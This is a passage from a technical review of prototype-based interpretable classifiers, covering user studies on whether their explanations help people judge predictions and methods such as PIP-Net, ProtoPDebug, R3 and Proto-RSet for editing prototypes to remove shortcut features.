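*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) included the group that HIVE lacked. Its classifiers are closely related to k-nearest neighbours and compare a photograph with real training images rather than learned prototypes. They find the 50 training images most similar to the photograph as a whole, reorder them by how well their five best pairs of patches match, and take a vote among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of the winning images, with boxes around the matching patches. The two versions, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, differ in how they pair the patches.

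About 60 people tested each explanation on each data set. They saw a photograph, the predicted label, a confidence score and sample images of the predicted class, and decided whether the label was correct. Half the labels were wrong. The table shows how often people judged correctly on CUB and on ImageNet's everyday objects and animals.

| Explanation | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 81.6% |
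| Nearest whole images | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| EMD-Corr | 67.6% | 78.9% |
| CHM-Corr | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 65.7% | 77.6% |

On CUB, the CHM-Corr explanation raised people's scores by about 4 points, and the boxes seem to account for nearly all of that gain. On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation at all. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that explanations can hinder people who already know the classes. This makes sense, since most people can recognise a toaster without help but can't tell two flycatchers apart. However, each classifier made its own predictions and each group saw a different set of photographs, so some of the differences may come from the images. The comparison with and without boxes is more reliable because both groups judged the same classifier.

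People who saw no explanation accepted 58.8% of the wrong labels on CUB, more than the 53.6% acceptance rate for ProtoPNet's errors in HIVE. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but this result makes it harder to blame the explanations for most of HIVE's high acceptance rates. The type of explanation did seem to matter. People accepted 66.8% of the wrong labels when they saw the nearest whole images, but 46.5% when they saw CHM-Corr's pairs of patches. The nearest whole images often look convincingly similar even when the prediction is wrong, while a badly matched pair of patches can reveal the error.

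People also rejected more correct labels with CHM-Corr, accepting 86.0% of them compared with 89.9% without an explanation. When half of the labels are wrong, the explanation still improves overall accuracy, but these classifiers are right on about 85% of CUB photographs. If people behaved the same way with that mixture, they would judge 82.6% of the labels correctly without an explanation and 81.1% with CHM-Corr, both lower than the 85% they would get by accepting every label. At these rates, the explanation improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. It could still be worthwhile at lower error rates if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

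Nguyen and colleagues also tested accepting the model's most confident predictions and having people judge only the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over CHM-Corr alone, but it helped an ordinary network with no explanations by the same amount, so the benefit probably came from the division of labour. On CUB, people added 0.8 points to CHM-Corr's accuracy and 0.1 to the ordinary network's. The ordinary network and its users were still more accurate overall (87.45% against 86.25%) because the network was more accurate on its own.

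### Reading brain recordings

Experts might benefit more from prototypes than lay people, because they know what to look for. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype model that sorts EEGs from intensive care patients into six types, such as seizures. The model has 45 prototypes, all real recordings. Fifteen represent cases between two types, because the types often blend into one another.

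Eight people with medical backgrounds, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. None was a specialist in reading EEGs. They had the model's help in one round, which was the first for some and the second for others. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. All eight were more accurate with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

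Practice can't explain most of this improvement. The five participants who had the model's help in the second round gained 27 points on average, but the three who had it in the first round still did 20 points better with it. Participants also took longer with the model's help, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25, so they probably weren't just copying its answer at a glance.

The study can't show how much the prototypes contributed, because the same screen showed both a similar prototype and a bar chart with the probability of each type. Someone who ignored the prototype and chose the tallest bar could have improved just as much. The participants' comments weakly suggest that the bar chart helped. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the model struggled most with finding a comparable EEG. Separating the two effects would have required a third round with only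 the bar chart.

The recordings may also have made the model look more helpful than it would be in a hospital, because Barnett and colleagues chose examples on which experts largely agreed. On the full data, pairs of experts agreed only 52% of the time. All seven people who answered the survey would recommend the system to medical professionals learning to read these patterns, which shows that they liked the whole system, including its probabilities.

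### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one doctor in obstetrics used ultrasound images of the fetus's head to estimate how far a pregnancy had progressed. They judged 65 images first without help, then with a prediction from an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with both the prediction and its explanation. At least a day passed between stages.

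The researchers adapted ProtoPNet to predict one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. They also removed small weights from the scoring layer, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. A short explanation could therefore cover most of the calculation.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days |
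| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The prediction reduced the error by 7.8 days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. If the study had compared only the first and last stages, as Barnett and colleagues did, the whole 9.2-day reduction might have seemed to come from the prototype explanations.

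The explanations may still have helped a little. Nicolson and colleagues report how much each clinician's error changed between the last two stages. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Ten people are too few to distinguish a useful effect from none. Everyone did the stages in the same order, so practice may also account for some of the improvement.

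Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians improved when they saw explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One who improved by 7.1 days went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%. Another, who got worse by 4.4 days, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and went from 97% agreement to 69%. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, an explanation could improve a clinician's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the model, or reduce it by discouraging them from doing so.

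Nicolson and colleagues measured this influence with the weight of advice:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a clinician first says 20 weeks, the model says 24 and the clinician then settles on 22.6, the clinician has moved 2.6 of the 4 weeks towards the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 when clinicians saw only predictions and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, but the increase was not significant. Clinicians' behaviour was counted as appropriate if they moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their first estimate, and didn't when it wasn't. Their behaviour was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, and this change was also not significant.

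Explanations didn't increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39. After the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their work than before.

Unlike the people who sorted recipes, these clinicians had some sense of whether the explanations helped them. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use this result to decide in advance who should see explanations.

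Some complaints were about the prototypes themselves. One clinician wrote that the heat maps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image", and that the model compared areas of the skull too blurred to judge by eye. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, and those in the study had no training in estimating it by eye, so they weren't used to treating resemblance to another scan as evidence. Explanations might work differently in a task where clinicians already compare images.

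### Do other explanations work better?

Trials of other kinds of explanation have had similarly mixed results. Nicolson and colleagues describe one in which explanations helped non-experts review X-rays but did not significantly help experts. In another, on choosing antidepressants, explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. A systematic review discussed in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones had no effect or lowered it.

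Written explanations from language models don't clearly improve people's decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions about census and student data with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on their accuracy. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive didn't make people follow the AI more often than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

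## Can people fix a model by editing its prototypes?

Even if prototypes rarely help people judge single predictions, they could help someone improve a model before anyone uses it. A person can scan a short list of prototypes and spot one that shows a branch, or the text printed on an X-ray. They can easily remove that prototype by setting its weights in the scoring layer to zero, which stops it from adding points to any class. An ordinary network may rely on the same branch, but it has no such list to check and usually no single part to switch off.

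### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, tried editing a model's prototypes using photographs of skin lesions. In their data set, half of the photographs of benign lesions include coloured calibration patches, but none of those of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "benign". This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in the data but has nothing to do with the disease.

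PIP-Net learned 43 prototypes for the patches. The researchers identified these using existing outlines of the patches, counting a prototype if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a patch. They then set the weights of these prototypes to zero, without retraining, which left 75 prototypes in use. To measure how much the network had relied on the shortcut, they also tested it on photographs of malignant lesions with patches pasted in. The table shows the share of photographs it classified correctly.

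| Test photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Before the edit, a pasted patch made the network call most malignant lesions benign, but afterwards it made little difference. The remaining gap of 3.6 points, about 13 of the 361 malignant photographs, may exist because other prototypes still respond slightly to the patches, or because some patches cover part of the lesion.

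Accuracy on the full test set fell slightly, almost entirely because accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 95.6% to 93.8%. Some of the disabled prototypes probably matched things other than patches, since only 20% of a prototype's matches had to overlap a patch for it to be disabled. Anyone choosing between the two versions by test accuracy alone would have kept the shortcut. The edited network still misses about 31% of malignant lesions, so it is not a good detector of skin cancer.

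A second case had a less satisfactory result. In a PIP-Net trained to find hip fractures, 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to one type of X-ray view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a fracture. When Nauta and colleagues disabled those prototypes, the network gave both classes a score of zero for about half of the images with that view, because it had no other evidence to use. Abstaining is safer than guessing from the view, but it leaves the doctor without help for these patients.

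Sometimes it is better to correct the data than to edit the prototypes. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which revealed that the data set contained follow-up X-rays the researchers had meant to exclude. They could remove those images before training again. A prototype for metal implants in the hand led them to an image with the wrong label.

### Editing the prototypes of a text model

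ProSeNet, which classifies a review by comparing it with whole prototype reviews, allows more kinds of edit. A user can create, revise or delete a prototype. The program then retrains the network while keeping the text of the prototypes fixed. It recalculates each prototype's latent vector from its text whenever the backbone changes, and it skips projection, which could replace the user's choice with another review.

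Ming and colleagues tested this procedure with workers on Mechanical Turk. In each of 70 questions, workers saw a review and three prototypes, and chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment to the review. One prototype was the most similar according to the model, and the other two were random. Workers could also answer "none of the above". Each question received about 12 valid responses, and Ming and colleagues counted the most common one as correct.

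The researchers then looked at the questions on which the model had disagreed with the majority. If the reviews closest to the model's chosen prototype had mixed sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the sentiments were consistent but the prototype was a misleading example of them, they replaced it with one of those reviews. They revised 13 of the 80 prototypes and removed 5. After retraining, accuracy on the test set rose by only 0.1%.

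In a second round with new answers from workers, the model agreed with the majority on 68.2% of questions, up from 61.8%, a gain of about four questions. The average worker's agreement with the majority also rose, from 66.7% to 69.8%, so the second round may have been slightly easier. The model gained only about two questions relative to the workers.

The edits were also based on errors in the first round. Some prototypes that lost a vote in that round would probably have done better in the second by chance, even without edits, and the study didn't retest unedited prototypes for comparison. Replacing misleading examples plausibly helps, but this is weak evidence for it. The task also measures only whether people and the model agree about which reviews are similar, not whether the edited prototypes would help anyone make a better decision.

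### Penalising forbidden prototypes

Deleting a prototype doesn't stop the network from learning it again in later training. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, addresses this by adding a penalty. The program shows a user the training images that match each prototype best. If the user sees a match with something irrelevant, the program cuts out that region and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. It then retrains the network with an extra term:

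forgetting = average over classes of [ max over p and f of similarity(p, f) ],

where p is any prototype of the class and f is any patch forbidden for that class. If two prototypes have similarities of 4.0 and 0.5 to a forbidden patch, only the 4.0 counts, so training pushes that prototype away from the patch first. The cycle repeats until the user finds nothing more to forbid. A user can forbid a patch for some classes only, since snow may be a good clue for "winter" and a bad one for "wolf".

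Users can also approve patches, and a second term trains the network to retain them. As written, this term raises the *lowest* similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any of its approved patches. Approving both a head and a wing would therefore also pull the head's prototype towards the wing, which could make the head and wing prototypes less distinct.

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on photographs of five bird species. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each, but not to the test photographs. After three corrections, one for each colour, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. An earlier method, which requires a person to mark the relevant pixels in each image, did worse even with every training image marked. This is probably because a single correction forbidding a blue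 square applies to every image that contains one.

Natural backgrounds were harder to correct for. For five species whose classification depended heavily on the background, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and a larger share of the prototypes' activation fell on the bird. But forbidding one shortcut sometimes led the network to another. For one species, a prototype that had matched tree branches matched a chain in the next round, and the user had to forbid that too.

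The method also improved a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, raising its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from different sources than the training data. But calling every test X-ray positive would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the COVID class, so the corrected network was still far from useful for diagnosis.

Laypeople can give useful feedback. In the conference version of *Concept-level debugging of part-prototype networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2023) report an online experiment in which laypeople's feedback was good enough to train networks without the shortcuts.

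### Learning from people's ratings

A ProtoPNet for 200 species has up to 2,000 prototypes, which is a lot for anyone to check. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a match. Workers rated 700 matches between prototypes and bird photographs from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted region was on the bird. The researchers used 500 of the ratings for training and turned them into pairs. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for two matches, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

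e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

For example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 give 62%. In 90% of the pairs made from the other 200 ratings, the reward model gave the higher reward to the match that people had rated higher.

The method, called R3, moves mediocre prototypes towards nearby patches with higher rewards. This doesn't help a prototype that shows the background, because the patches closest to it are also background. For the worst prototypes, R3 instead tries random patches from photographs of the same species until one has a high enough reward. Finally, it retrains the entire network.

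The last step, retraining, is essential. With a ResNet34 backbone, accuracy on CUB fell from 78.7% to 58.1% when the prototypes changed, then rose to 80.2% after retraining. Five of the six networks ended up 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate than they started, although some of this gain may come from the additional training. The average reward also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but the method was designed to increase it. A separate measure of how much of the activation falls on the bird rose from 73% to 87%. This is better evidence, though the workers were instructed to reward much the same thing.

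Too little feedback made the model worse. The six original networks together were 82.9% accurate. R3 raised this to 84.4% with 500 ratings, but lowered it to 77.7% with 100 and 80.2% with 200. With fewer ratings, the reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately, and retraining did not restore the lost accuracy.

Even accurate feedback could harm a model if people reject features that help to identify a bird. Li, Netzorg and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype may respond to texture or contrast in a way that looks wrong to a person. Their workers also rated one photograph at a time, so they couldn't penalise a prototype for matching a head in one photograph and a wing in another. Elhadri and colleagues point out that both R3 and ProtoPDebug need prototypes that represent only one thing, because a mixture is hard to approve or reject. The YoursProtoP method lets users split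 such mixtures. *Personalized Interpretability*, by Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, reports a user study in which this made prototypes more consistent without lowering accuracy.

### Searching many equally good models

Retraining after every correction is slow, and a user may have to wait hours to see whether an edit worked. Proto-RSet, from Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoids this by describing a large set of good models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. Finding all such networks would be impossible, so Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the scoring layer. If w* is the best list of weights, it accepts any list w for which

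½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ allowed increase in training loss.

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from w*, including the effect of moving two weights together. The allowed increase is usually 10% of the lowest loss.

Suppose we want to remove one of two similar prototypes in a class, each with a weight of 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to 0 alone raises the loss by 0.5. If we also raise the second weight to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095. If the allowed increase is 0.1, we can remove the first prototype, but only if the second takes over most of its weight. If no choice of the other weights keeps the loss within the limit, the program reports that it can't remove the prototype.

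The same thing happens in real networks. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype for a bird called the least auklet, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. Preparing each trained network took less than 20 minutes, and each removal then took at most a few seconds. Deleting a prototype and refitting all the other weights also preserved accuracy, but took much longer.

To test Proto-RSet with people, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They asked workers on Prolific, another website for paid tasks, to remove the prototypes that showed only squares. Thirty-one people chose which prototypes to remove, and the table compares four ways of removing them. The accuracy figures are for photographs without squares.

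| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Zero weights only | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 |
| Zero weights, then retrain the scoring layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but the standard deviation of its results was 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. It also applied instructions less reliably. For one user who had found all the obvious squares, 6.3% of ProtoPDebug's prototypes still showed squares after editing, compared with 0.5% of Proto-RSet's.

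The study probably overstates how well people find bad prototypes. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 submissions because participants either found too few squares or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The remaining participants removed 81 prototypes on average, although the researchers had counted only 27 that were clearly about squares. Some of the others may have been partly about squares, but people may also have removed useful ones. Coloured squares are also much easier to spot than most shortcuts in medical images.

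Removing the squares also didn't make Proto-RSet more accurate on ordinary photographs. Proto-RSet leaves the backbone unchanged, so it can only reweight features the network has already learned.

### When a removed shortcut returns

Setting a prototype's weight to zero doesn't always stop the information it carried from affecting the prediction. In Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, the network still relied on the yellow square after they removed the two prototypes that appeared to show it. A latent vector can depend on pixels outside the displayed patch, so removing every prototype that looks like background may leave others that look like part of the object but also respond to the background.

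Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort skin lesions into seven types, and judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Their editing method, Proto-RSet, removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method did not allow the tenth to be removed, though it appeared to show something other than the lesion. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

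Donnelly and colleagues present the refusal as an advantage, because it warns users when an edit would hurt the model's performance. But Proto-RSet limits the *training* loss. Removing a shortcut that works well throughout the training data raises that loss, so the program is more likely to refuse. The strongest shortcuts may therefore be the hardest to remove. They partly recognise this, since they allowed a larger increase in loss for the photographs with squares.

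They eventually removed the tenth prototype by adding 25 random patches as new candidates. Nine of these showed mostly background. After removing those and the original ten, they had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as at the start. The new prototypes may have captured real features of the lesions, or they may have carried the same information as the old ones in patches that look medically relevant. Pasting the suspected shortcut into new images, as Nauta and colleagues did with the coloured patches, can distinguish the two, but testing on photographs with the same backgrounds can't.

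Other researchers try to keep shortcuts out from the start. *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024) trains the model using outlines of the lesions, to keep prototypes inside them, and users' choices of relevant prototypes. The outlines prevent a prototype from showing a calibration patch beside the lesion, but a latent vector from inside the outline can still depend on pixels outside it. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the backbone to separate signs of disease from features of the surroundings, without labels for either. If that works, it would deal with the shortcut in the latent space, which deleting prototypes can't do.
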